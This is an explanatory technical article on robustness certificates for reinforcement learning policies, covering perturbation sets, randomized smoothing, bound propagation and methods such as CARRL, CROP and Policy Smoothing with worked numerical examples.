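# Certifying the robustness of reinforcement learning policies beyond norm-bounded observation errors: actions, dynamics and behaviour over time

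## What a robustness certificate for a policy states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to act well in an environment. For example, a robot arm might learn to lift cups, or a car to keep its lane. The agent learns a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that maps its observations to actions. A policy that does well in training can fail badly if a sensor, a motor or the weight of the cup differs slightly from training. A robustness certificate is a guarantee, either certain or holding with a stated confidence, that a policy keeps some property under every disturbance in a stated set.

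The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and a transition rule P(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. One run of the task is an episode, and its return is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. If there are only a few possible actions, an agent can learn Q and take the action with the highest Q-value.

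### The five parts of a certificate

Every robustness certificate for a policy has five parts. The perturbation set contains the disturbances the policy must withstand, and the guaranteed property is what stays true under all of them. The property may be that the action at a given state does not change, that the return stays above a bound, or that the whole trajectory meets some requirement, such as never entering an unsafe region. The horizon is how long the guarantee lasts, either one decision or an episode of fixed length. The fourth part is the assumptions about the environment. Some proofs require the transition rule, or a limit on how sharply the next state changes with the action, and others require neither. The fifth part is the confidence, which is complete for a deductive proof and lower for a bound based on samples.

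Two published certificates show how much the parts of a certificate can vary. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) bounds the reward of an agent whose observations an attacker corrupts. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptance test for a policy that a vendor delivers as a sealed program, which the buyer can query but not inspect.

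| Part | Kumar and colleagues | GS and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Every sequence of observation errors within one total budget | Random sensor and motor noise of a stated intensity |
| Property | Expected total reward stays above a threshold | Probability of a failed episode stays below a limit |
| Horizon | An episode with a finite number of steps | One episode |
| Environment | No assumptions, not even the Markov property | Test episodes are independent draws from the same conditions |
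| Confidence | Less than complete, since reward estimates come from sampled episodes | Chosen in advance, for example 90 per cent |

The top row matters most. The set on the left includes the worst noise sequence an attacker could pick, but the guarantee on the right does not cover that choice, because CORE-RL yields a statistical certificate for randomly drawn disturbances.

GS and colleagues also distinguish two percentages that are easy to confuse. The confidence level measures uncertainty about the true failure rate after a finite number of tests, and the reliability threshold is the failure rate the buyer will accept. By their formula, 45 test episodes without a failure give 90 per cent confidence that the policy fails less than 5 per cent of the time. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent takes 90 such episodes and leaves the accepted failure rate at 5 per cent.

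### Observation, action and dynamics perturbations

A robot arm that has to lift a cup can face three kinds of perturbation. If its camera is crooked and reports every object one centimetre too far to the left, the policy computes its action from s + δ while the environment evolves from the true state s. This is an observation perturbation. If the camera is accurate but a worn shoulder motor delivers four fifths of the commanded torque, the policy's input is correct, but the environment receives a different action from the one the policy chose. This is an action perturbation. If the camera and motor both work properly but the cup weighs twice as much as the training cups, the same state and torque lead to a different next state. This is a dynamics perturbation, because the transition rule itself has changed.

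*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a test bench built on this division, with separate "disruptors" for the agent's observations, its actions and the environment. The line between actions and environment depends partly on how the action is defined. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies action noise as a change in transitions, because if a is the command the policy issued, noise that enters afterwards alters P(s′|s,a). The distinction is still useful for certification because a limit on motor error is usually much easier to write down than a limit on everything that might change in the physics.

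Much of the literature uses "state perturbation" for errors in the observation, such as those from a crooked camera, which leave the state itself unchanged. This usage is associated with the state-adversarial MDP of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In that model an attacker replaces the state s with some ν(s) from an allowed set B(s), the policy acts on ν(s), and the environment transitions from s. Their example is a car that hits a wall because a faulty GPS reading makes it plan a route from the wrong location. The name makes some sense, since the policy's input in a plain MDP is the state. But other authors use the term for changes to the state itself. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, place stray onions and dishes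 on the counters of a simulated kitchen before the episode starts. A certificate against "state perturbations" in the usual sense does not cover such changes to the environment.

Robustness to one kind of disturbance does not necessarily carry over to another. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) evaluated 17 robust training methods over 273 perturbation configurations. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well.

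### Norms, budgets and adversaries

Limiting a perturbation requires a measure of its size, usually an lₚ norm. For a perturbation δ with components δ₁ to δₙ, the lₚ norm is (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p). If δ = (3, −4, 0), the l₁ norm is the sum of the absolute values, 7, the l₂ norm is the ordinary length, 5, and the l∞ norm is the largest absolute value, 4. The l₀ norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts the nonzero entries, here 2. On a camera image, an l₀ limit allows an attacker to change a few pixels by any amount, while an l∞ limit allows a slight change to every pixel. The inputs that can be reached with perturbations of norm at most ε form a ball around the true input, which in two dimensions is a diamond for l₁, a disc for l₂ and a square for l∞.

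Using one ε for every component suits pixels, which share a scale, but it suits a robot's state less well. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) notes that positions, angles and joint torques have different units and measurement errors, and gives each component its own limit. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026) shows how much this matters in a small experiment on a trained policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The experiment added a constant 0.4 to one component of the policy's observation at a time. The undisturbed policy earned a reward of about 3,548. Offsets to the torso's angle and to its angular velocity both have an l∞ norm of 0.4, but the policy earned 3,584 with the first and 415 with the second.

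Since a policy acts many times, the limit must also specify how errors add up over an episode. A per-step budget caps each error separately. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) requires ‖δₜ‖₂ ≤ ε at every step t. An episode budget caps the whole sequence. Kumar and colleagues require √(Σ‖δₜ‖₂²) ≤ B and let the attacker divide B among the steps, for instance by saving it for the moments in the video game Pong when the ball is close to the paddle. An error of size 0.1 at each of 100 steps gives a total of 0.1 × √100 = 1, so a certificate for B = 1 covers that attack as well as a single error of size 1. Over 10,000 steps the same per-step error needs B = 10, so a fixed episode budget allows a smaller constant error per step as episodes get longer.

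Adversaries differ in what they know as well as in how much they may disturb the system. A non-adaptive adversary fixes its disturbances before the episode begins. An adaptive one chooses each disturbance after seeing the states, observations and actions so far, so it can wait until the agent is in a vulnerable state. If a defence adds random noise to the observations, an adaptive adversary's later disturbances depend on the earlier noise. Kumar and colleagues show that the standard proof for image classifiers then fails, because the attack is no longer independent of the noise.

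### Two tools for a single prediction

That standard proof belongs to randomized smoothing, which, like bound propagation, grew up in image classification, where a model makes one prediction and stops.

Smoothing starts from any classifier f and an input x. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every component of x, run f, and repeat many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f returns this class with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then g gives the same answer everywhere within l₂ distance

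R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

This is because an attacker who moves x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds largely overlap when δ is short compared with σ. Among all classifiers that fit the observed p, the winning class's probability falls most for the one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, and even there it is still Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, the winning class keeps a probability of at least 61 per cent after a shift of 0.5. At a shift of 0.64, this lower bound reaches one half and the guarantee ends.

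The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or design, but p has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of a wrong radius. At those settings R cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even when every copy gets the same label. Raising σ helps only up to a point, because heavy noise makes the classifier much less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the share of images with a correct and certified label fell from 49 per cent at radius 0.5 to 12 per cent at radius 3. The certificate also applies to g, not f, so for a policy, as Chen and colleagues point out, the guarantee covers only the smoothed version.

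Bound propagation uses the network's internal structure. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, replaces each input number with an interval and computes an interval for every unit, layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, represent each interval by a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and offsets b maps the centre to Wμ + b and the radius to |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU, the common unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, is then applied to both ends of the interval.

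Suppose two sensor readings are 0.5 and 0.2, each with a possible error of up to 0.2, and a layer has two units without offsets, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂. The first unit has centre 0.3 and radius 0.4, so its interval is [−0.1, 0.7], which the ReLU turns into [0, 0.7]. The second has centre 0.9 and radius 0.6, so its interval is [0.3, 1.5], which the ReLU leaves unchanged. If the output is the sum of both units, it must lie in [0.3, 2.2]. This proves, without sampling, that a gripper that closes whenever the output exceeds 0.25 will close under every allowed error.

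The interval is wider than the output's true range, which is [0.6, 1.8], because the calculation treats the units as independent. In fact, the first peaks when x₂ is 0 and the second when x₂ is 0.4. If the gripper's threshold were 0.5 instead of 0.25, the property would still hold, but the method would fail to prove it. Exact methods avoid such failures, but the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and as of 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that scaled beyond moderate-sized networks of about 100,000 units. Interval bounds take about as much computation as running the network twice. Training the network with these bounds in mind makes them much tighter, and according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods of certified training are based on them.

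### Surviving an attack is not a proof

Most work on robust policies reports empirical robustness, which is how much reward a trained policy still earns under the best attacks the researchers have. This reward is an upper bound on the worst case, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound. The true worst case may be far below anything the attacks found. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A strong attack, with 200 optimization steps from each of 10 random starting points, could not make the network misread a certain image of an eight. An exhaustive search within the same limits on changes to the image found a version that the network read as a two.

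Policies have the same history. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained the attacker itself by reinforcement learning. The learned attacker made simulated robots run the wrong way, whereas earlier strong attacks had made them stop moving. It also lowered the reward of agents that the same group had trained for robustness a year before. A defence can also hide weaknesses from the usual attacks without removing them. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning resist attacks that follow the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, but that other attacks still find the bad inputs.

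A certificate's guarantee holds only for the perturbations in its set. A proof that the arm tolerates two centimetres of camera error does not show that it tolerates a worn motor. When a conservative method finds no proof, the policy may still be safe, as the gripper was.

A robustness certificate is simpler to state for a classifier, which has one right answer per image and doesn't affect which image comes next. A policy's action changes the state and therefore everything the policy observes later. Everett and colleagues add that some wrong actions do far more harm than others, whereas supervised learning typically penalizes all wrong labels equally. In Pong, a changed action may do no harm while the ball is moving away, but a small error repeated at every step may slowly drive a robot arm into a wall. Which perturbation set and which guaranteed property, then, suit a policy that acts repeatedly?

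## Keeping the same action when observations are slightly wrong

Most early certificates for policies used a ball of small observation errors as the perturbation set, and many guaranteed that the policy's action would not change. This property is action consistency. A policy with a finite list of actions has it at a state s if π(s + δ) = π(s) for every δ in the ball. If the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, this means that the best action a* at s stays best throughout the ball:

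Q(ŝ, a*) ≥ Q(ŝ, a) for every ŝ in the ball and every other action a.

A continuous action, such as a motor torque, can take any value in a range, so even a tiny observation error usually changes it slightly. The guarantee is therefore a limit U on the size of that change: ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ ≤ U for every ŝ in the ball.

In a test, the true state is available, so the certifier centres the ball there. In operation, the agent has only the observation, but the check still works with the ball centred on that. The true state is within ε of the observation, so if the action is the same throughout the ball, perfect sensors would have led to the same action.

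### From the state-adversarial MDP to certified actions

The theory behind this goal comes from the state-adversarial MDP of Zhang and colleagues. They assume that the attacker, who shows the agent some ŝ from B(s) in place of s, follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. The worst-case value V(s) of a fixed policy then satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

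If we start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, we converge to the true worst case. In a small environment with known transitions, the result would be a return certificate. But the formula requires the transition rule P, which most deep reinforcement learning agents never learn, and an exact minimum over B(s) at every state.

Finding the best policy under attack is harder still. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best at every state, but Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example where, under attack, a stochastic policy beats every deterministic one and no policy is best at every state.

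They therefore bound the loss indirectly. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a state and at any allowed observation of it. This distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two sets of possible actions do not overlap. The attack then lowers the value by at most αD, where

α = 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R_max

and R_max is the largest absolute reward for one step. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, whereas the value itself cannot exceed 100. The theorem is informative only if D is below about 0.005.

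It does, however, suggest that a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each action, should keep the same action when its observations are slightly wrong. A DQN policy puts all its probability on one action, so D is 0 if the action never changes and 1 if it changes anywhere. When D is 0, the attack does not reduce the policy's reward, but when D is 1, the theorem gives no useful limit on the loss.

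Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to DQN training for states where an observation inside the ball could give another action a higher Q-value than the best one. To certify the best action a*, they compute an upper bound on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) over the ball for every other action a. If none of these bounds is above zero, the action cannot change. The bounds come from a convex relaxation that encloses each ReLU between straight lines and is tighter than interval bound propagation.

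The tests used agents playing four Atari video games and allowed every pixel to change by up to 1/255 of its range. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches the allowed images in small steps for one that changes the agent's action.

| Game | Share of actions certified | Reward without attack | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
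| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1,235 | 1,232 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,732 |

An ordinary DQN had no certified actions in any of the games, and in Pong the attack lowered its score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. The certified agents took about 50 hours to train instead of 15, and the one for Freeway scored 30 without an attack, compared with 34 for the ordinary DQN. A version trained with PGD instead of the relaxation also kept its perfect score in Pong under attack, but none of its actions could be certified.

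The experiments with continuous actions used two other training algorithms. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a network that outputs a single action, with each component scaled to between −1 and 1. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the certified limit on how far the action could move averaged 0.169 in ℓ₂ norm, compared with 2.484 after ordinary training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a policy that draws its action from a Gaussian distribution, so the certificate limits the KL divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. For Hopper, this limit fell from 32 to 0.12. Even a divergence of 0.12 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.25, about 50 times the largest distance for which the theorem was useful in the example above.

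### CARRL: the action with the best worst case

An agent must still act when a certificate fails. Everett and colleagues point out that most work on certified classifiers only flags sensitive decisions, which is of little use to a robot in traffic. Their algorithm, CARRL, changes the decision instead. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) introduced CARRL in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* and described it as the first formulation of robustness certification for deep reinforcement learning.

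For each action, CARRL computes a lower bound on the Q-value over all states that fit the observation, and takes the action with the highest bound. Suppose a robot sees a pedestrian but does not know the exact position. Going straight has a Q-value of 0.8 at the observed position, but between 0.2 and 0.9 across the possible positions. Turning has a Q-value of 0.6 at the observed position, and between 0.5 and 0.7 across the possible positions. A DQN goes straight, but CARRL turns because its lower bound for turning is higher. The certificate is the largest Q-value any action could have minus the guaranteed Q-value of the chosen action, here 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The robot loses at most this much in Q-value by not knowing the true position. This limits regret but does not guarantee action consistency, since CARRL's action may differ from the DQN's.

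Computing the exact minimum would take too long on a robot. CARRL encloses each ReLU between straight lines, which gives a lower bound of the form w·s + c, with one weight in w for each input. A formula gives the minimum of this bound over a ball. With a separate error limit εᵢ for each input, the minimum is the bound's value at the observation minus Σ εᵢ|wᵢ|. On a small network for balancing a pole on a cart, the whole calculation took 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.24 milliseconds for running the network alone. A slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action as CARRL at more than 99 per cent of steps when ε was below 0.1.

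In the pole-balancing task, an attack of size 0.075 on every input cut the DQN's average reward from 200 to 105. CARRL brought it back to 200 by allowing for errors of up to 0.1. In a second simulation, a robot with 11 possible headings had to pass another moving agent whose position it observed with errors. Allowing for small errors reduced collisions, but the reward fell sharply when the allowance exceeded about 0.2. At 2.0, the robot steered away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

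In the Pong experiment, the attacker moved the ball down by up to seven pixels instead of adding a norm-bounded error to the observation. Everett and colleagues evaluated the network at every position the ball could have had. There were only a few, so the worst-case Q-values were exact. The agent did best when it allowed for roughly the shift the attacker used.

### CROP: a certified radius at every step

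Wu and colleagues certify an unchanged action by randomized smoothing. Their framework, CROP, averages the Q-values over noisy copies of the observation, so that Q̃(s, a) is the mean of Q(s + Δ, a) for Gaussian noise Δ of standard deviation σ. The policy takes the action with the highest average. If all Q-values lie between V_min and V_max, each average can be rescaled to a number between 0 and 1:

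q(a) = (Q̃(s, a) − V_min) / (V_max − V_min).

With a₁ as the best action and a₂ as the runner-up, the certified radius is

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q(a₁)) − Φ⁻¹(q(a₂))].

The proof uses the fact that moving the observation by δ changes each action's score, σΦ⁻¹(q(a)), by at most ‖δ‖₂. An attacker can therefore lower the best action's score and raise the runner-up's by at most ‖δ‖₂ each, so the two scores cannot meet until ‖δ‖₂ reaches half the original gap between them.

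Suppose σ = 0.1, the Q-values lie between −10 and 10, and the two averages are 3 and −3. The rescaled values are 0.65 and 0.35, which gives a radius of about 0.039. In practice the averages are estimated from samples, so CROP subtracts a margin of error from the best action's average and adds it to the runner-up's. With 100 samples and a 5 per cent error rate for each bound, the margin is 2.45 and the radius falls to 0.007. With 10,000 samples, the margin is 0.24 and the radius is about 0.035. For comparison, a change of 1/255 in every pixel of an 84 × 84 image has an ℓ₂ norm of about 0.33.

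The radius also depends on the assumed range of Q-values. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, calculate that with 100 samples the same averages give a radius of 0.086 if the range is −3.5 to 3.5. CROP estimates the range from sampled episodes and clips every Q-value to it before averaging, so the range is correct for the clipped network and the certificate is valid. This answers their objection that the radius will be too large if the true range is wider than the estimate. A bad estimate does harm the policy, because two good actions whose values are both clipped at the upper limit become indistinguishable.

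Wu and colleagues measured the radius at each step for agents trained with nine methods. In Freeway the agents could tolerate noise of up to σ = 1, while in Pong nearly all of them needed a σ between 0.01 and 0.03. More noise smooths the averaged Q-function but also narrows the gap between the top two actions. In Freeway, extra noise increased the radius for agents trained against worst-case perturbations but barely helped an ordinary DQN. In Pong, the agents trained with the convex relaxation of Zhang and colleagues had the largest radii, and every agent's radius rose and fell in a regular cycle as the ball moved back and forth.

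### Smoothed policies with continuous actions

Sun and colleagues extended smoothing to PPO by taking the median of each action component over the noisy copies. If an attacker moves the observation by at most ε in ℓ₂ norm, the new median must lie between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the outputs at the original observation. For ε = σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the policy's torque is 0.42 at the 31st percentile and 0.48 at the 69th, the attacker can't move the median torque outside that interval. For ε = 2σ, the percentiles are the 2nd and 98th, so the interval covers nearly everything the policy outputs under noise.

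Earlier smoothed agents performed poorly, mainly because their networks had not been trained on such noise. Sun and colleagues compared agents in Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner on a scale where an ordinary DQN without an attack scores 1. The DQN of Zhang and colleagues scored 0.949, but only 0.345 once it was smoothed. Sun and colleagues' agent, S-DQN, has an extra network trained to remove the noise before the observation reaches the Q-network. It also replaces CROP's averages with votes. The action with the highest Q-value for each noisy copy gets one vote, so the range is always 0 to 1 and doesn't have to be estimated. S-DQN scored 0.989 without an attack. When every pixel could change by 0.05, its best version scored 0.735, while the strongest unsmoothed agent scored 0.216.

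The PPO experiments used Hopper and Walker2d. An agent that combined smoothing with the training penalty of Zhang and colleagues scored 0.604 under the worst of four attacks, compared with 0.266 without smoothing. Sun and colleagues list those older agents as having no action bound in their summary of the field, although the 2020 paper had already reported such bounds for DDPG.

The same study found that earlier tests had made smoothed agents look safer than they were. In Freeway, a standard PGD attack lowered S-DQN's score from 34 to 32, but an attack that included the smoothing noise in its search lowered it to 6.6. In RoadRunner, the standard attack lowered the score from 47,480 to 17,740, and the new one lowered it to 0. Certificates do not cover attacks this large. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by 0.05 gives a change with an ℓ₂ norm of 4.2. Even if 99.9 per cent of the noisy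 copies led to the same action, certifying it against that change would take noise with a σ of about 1.4, which is more than the full pixel range of 0 to 1.

### Why certification began with observations and single actions

By 2020 many methods existed for certifying image classifiers, and a DQN that plays a video game is very close to a classifier because it receives an image and picks one of a few outputs. Zhang and colleagues note that if the action at the clean observation is treated as the correct label, many techniques for robust classification apply directly. Lütjens and colleagues took their bounds from Fast-Lin, which its developers had used on image classifiers. The attacks also came from work on image classifiers. Researchers had already shown that slightly altered frames could ruin an Atari agent's score, so a small ball around each frame was the obvious thing to defend.

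Certifying action consistency also needs no model of the environment, since bound propagation needs the network's weights and smoothing needs only its outputs. A guarantee on reward is much harder to prove. Zhang and colleagues explain that even with a proven limit on how far a continuous action can change, it is still necessary to work out how that change affects the reward. They consider this hard in all but the simplest environments because the dynamics can be complex, and they left it for future work.

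The calculation deals with one step at a time, so the computation per step does not grow with the length of the episode. For small networks, it is fast enough to run while a robot is moving. Everett and colleagues described this as a starting point, and the open problems they listed included observation errors outside ℓₚ balls, disturbance forces that change the transitions, and attackers that plan several steps ahead.

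### Where action consistency and good behaviour come apart

A changed action may do no harm, as in Pong while the ball is moving away. Everett and colleagues note that four of the six actions in Pong have no effect, so swapping one of these for another is always harmless. When a swap is harmless, the true Q-values of the two actions are nearly equal, which tends to make the certified radius small where a mistake does little harm. The cycle that Wu and colleagues saw in Pong fits this, since they give the ball flying towards the paddle as an example of a state in which the agent is confident. RoadRunner may be another case. Fewer than half of the agent's actions had a certificate, yet its reward did not fall even under a 50-step attack. Perhaps the other actions changed harmlessly, but the result would be the same if they never changed and the bounds were too loose to prove it.

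An unchanged action may also be a bad one, because action consistency only compares the policy with itself. A car that drives into a wall whether its GPS signal is perfect or slightly wrong is consistent. Work on image classifiers largely avoids this problem by counting only images that are both certified and correctly classified, but a policy has no list of correct actions to check against. In the three-state example of Zhang and colleagues, a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random is immune to every observation attack. It earns 50, while the best policy earns 100 without an attack and 0 with one. Which policy is the better choice depends on how likely an attack is.

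For continuous actions, a tight limit on how much the action can change does not guarantee a small loss in reward. The DDPG agent for Hopper had an average certified limit of only 0.050, yet the strongest attack lowered its reward from 3,128 to 1,202. In InvertedPendulum, a simpler balancing task, the limit was 0.787, but no attack lowered the reward. Small errors at every step can make the hopping robot fall, but the pendulum controller can apparently correct much larger ones.

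CARRL avoids some of these problems because it compares actions by their consequences, as estimated by Q. But the bounds apply to the network's Q-values, and the network may be wrong. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the correct Q-function. If the network could be off by up to 0.1, the regret limit of 0.4 in the pedestrian example would rise to 0.6, since each of the two Q-values being compared could be off by that much. In practice nobody knows the size of this error. Excessive caution can increase it by taking the robot into situations it rarely met in training, which is one explanation Everett and colleagues give for the drop in reward at large ε. Even the correct Q-function assumes accurate observations after the current step, so it does not give the return under a continuing attack.

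### From one step to the whole episode

Certificates that each action stays the same can together guarantee the outcome of a whole episode. Wu and colleagues argue that in a deterministic environment, if ε is below the smallest certified radius along a trajectory, the attacked agent takes the same actions, reaches the same states and earns the same reward. This holds even against an adaptive adversary, because planning ahead doesn't help an attacker who cannot change any single action. In a random environment, the guarantee requires a certificate at every state the agent might reach, and the probabilities of all trajectories then stay the same. The guarantee preserves the policy's performance, whether good or bad.

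The conditions are strict, but the agent of Zhang and colleagues met them in Pong, where every action in the test episodes had a certificate. They point out that the guarantee covers only the starting positions they tested. With smoothing, each radius also has some chance of being wrong. For 95 per cent confidence over 1,000 steps, it is enough to keep the error rate at each step to 0.005 per cent. This takes about 3.3 times as many samples as a 5 per cent error rate, for the same margin of error.

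If the action at even one uncertified step might change, the agent may reach states that were not on the original trajectory, and the certificates for later steps no longer apply. Zhang and colleagues note that the certifier would then have to follow every possible action. With n uncertified steps and m possible actions at each, there are mⁿ trajectories to check. In BankHeist, where 98.4 per cent of steps are certified, an episode of 1,000 steps has 16 uncertified ones, which makes 65,536 trajectories even with only two possible actions at each. At RoadRunner's rate, the number of trajectories has 159 digits. CROP can search the tree of trajectories when it is small enough, while the Policy Smoothing method of Kumar and colleagues bounds the total reward without certifying individual actions.

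## Guaranteeing the total reward of an episode

A return certificate guarantees that no attack within a stated budget can push the expected total reward of an episode below a stated value. This is weaker than action consistency in one way, since the attacker may change any number of actions. But it is usually closer to what a robot's operator wants to know. A car that hits the wall every time, with or without an attack, has consistent actions but a low certified return. A single uncertified action can also invalidate a guarantee built up step by step, while a return certificate still holds if changing that action keeps the expected total reward above the stated value.

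### Smoothing a whole episode

In Policy Smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each observation and acts on the result. The network runs only once per step, unlike in CROP's per-step certificates, because the sampling happens beforehand. The certifier plays thousands of noisy episodes without an attacker to estimate the probability p of some event, such as winning the game. The certificate then bounds how far an attacker with an episode budget of B could lower p.

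The proof for an image classifier compares two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, one of them shifted. An adaptive attacker can change the shape. Suppose an episode has two steps and each observation is a single number. Without an attack, the two noise values form a round cloud in the plane. The attacker leaves the first observation alone and infers from the agent's action whether the first noise value was positive or negative. It then pushes the second observation up if that value was positive and down if it was negative. Half of the cloud moves up and the other half down, so the result is no longer a shifted copy of the original and the classifier proof does not apply.

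Kumar and colleagues first show that it is enough to consider deterministic attackers. If an attacker chooses some perturbations at random, the agent's chance of winning is an average over those choices. At least one choice must be at least as bad for the agent as the average, so an attacker who always makes that choice does at least as much damage.

The next step uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about telling two distributions apart. Among all events that have probability p without an attack, it identifies the one that a given attack makes least likely. This event contains the episodes with the lowest ratio of attacked to unattacked probability. If the agent receives a total offset ηₜ at step t, made up of the perturbation δₜ and the noise, this ratio is

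the product over all steps of exp[(‖ηₜ‖² − ‖ηₜ − δₜ‖²)/(2σ²)].

The environment does not appear in this formula, so the method needs no model of the dynamics. Given the same history of states and noisy observations, the environment and the policy respond in the same way with or without an attacker, so their probabilities cancel.

With an adaptive attacker, the worst-case event can still have a very complicated shape. The adaptive version of the lemma simplifies it by working backwards from the end of the episode. The attacker first spends any leftover budget at the last step, which cannot raise the worst-case probability. Once the history before the last two perturbations is fixed, the remaining noise is an ordinary round Gaussian cloud, and only the length of a shift matters, not its direction. The attacker can therefore move the last step's budget into the step before without changing the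 worst-case probability. Repeating this moves the whole budget into one component of the first observation. What remains is a single Gaussian variable shifted by B, and the result is

P(event under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For an agent that wins 95 per cent of its noisy episodes, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645. With B = σ, the agent still wins with probability at least Φ(0.645), or about 0.74. With B = 2σ, the guarantee falls to Φ(−0.355), or about 0.36. A real attacker in Pong would gain little by using the whole perturbation on the first frame, when the ball may be nowhere near the paddle. The proof shows only that no adaptive attack in any environment can do more damage than a first-step attack in the worst environment.

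To bound an expected return, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the event "the total reward is at least x" for every x and add up the results. Suppose an agent can score 0, 100 or 200 points. It scores at least 100 in 95 per cent of noisy episodes and 200 in 50 per cent, so its mean is 95 + 50 = 145. With B = σ, the formula guarantees probabilities of at least 74 and 16 per cent, so the certified mean is about 90. In practice the probabilities are estimated from sampled episodes. With 10,000 episodes, a 95 per cent confidence bound on the whole reward distribution lowers each estimate by about 1.4 percentage points.

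### Why no formula can do better

Kumar and colleagues prove that this bound is tight by constructing a one-step game that attains it. The policy takes the first action if the first component of its noisy observation is below a threshold, and the second action otherwise. Only the first action earns a reward. If the threshold is 1.645σ above the component's true value, the agent wins 95 per cent of the time without an attack. An attacker who raises the component by σ lowers this to 74 per cent, the value the bound gives. A certifier who knows only that a policy wins 95 per cent of its noisy episodes can't rule out this game. So for Gaussian noise and an ℓ₂ budget of σ, no valid method can guarantee more than 74 per cent from that information.

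Knowing the whole distribution of rewards does not improve the guarantee either. The game can be changed so that the reward falls gradually as the noisy component rises, while still producing the distribution the certifier has seen. A shift of B then lowers the probability of reaching each reward level by exactly the amount in the formula. A better guarantee for the same policy, noise and budget therefore requires knowledge of the dynamics.

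### From one round of Pong to a full game

The experiments used four tasks. In each, the attacker could alter a frame or measurement only once, when it first arrived, and the alteration then stayed in the agent's memory.

| Task | Observation | Episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Four measurements of a cart and its pole | Up to 200 steps | 1 for each step the pole stays up |
| Pong, one round | 84 × 84 image | About 100 steps | 1 for winning the round |
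| Freeway | 84 × 84 image | 250 steps | 1 for each road crossing |
| Mountain Car | Position and velocity | Up to 999 steps | 1 for reaching the goal |

The agents in the first three tasks were DQNs, while the Mountain Car agent used DDPG because its action, an acceleration, is continuous. Kumar and colleagues computed each certificate from 10,000 episodes at 95 per cent confidence. They also attacked undefended agents with a method that changes an action only if doing so lowers the Q-value by more than a set amount, which saves the budget for critical moments.

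In Cartpole and one-round Pong, the smoothed agents' guaranteed reward was higher than the reward the undefended agents earned under this attack. This is a strong result because the guaranteed reward is a worst case. The undefended Cartpole agent that saw five frames at a time was much easier to attack than the one that saw a single frame, probably because it had 20 inputs instead of four.

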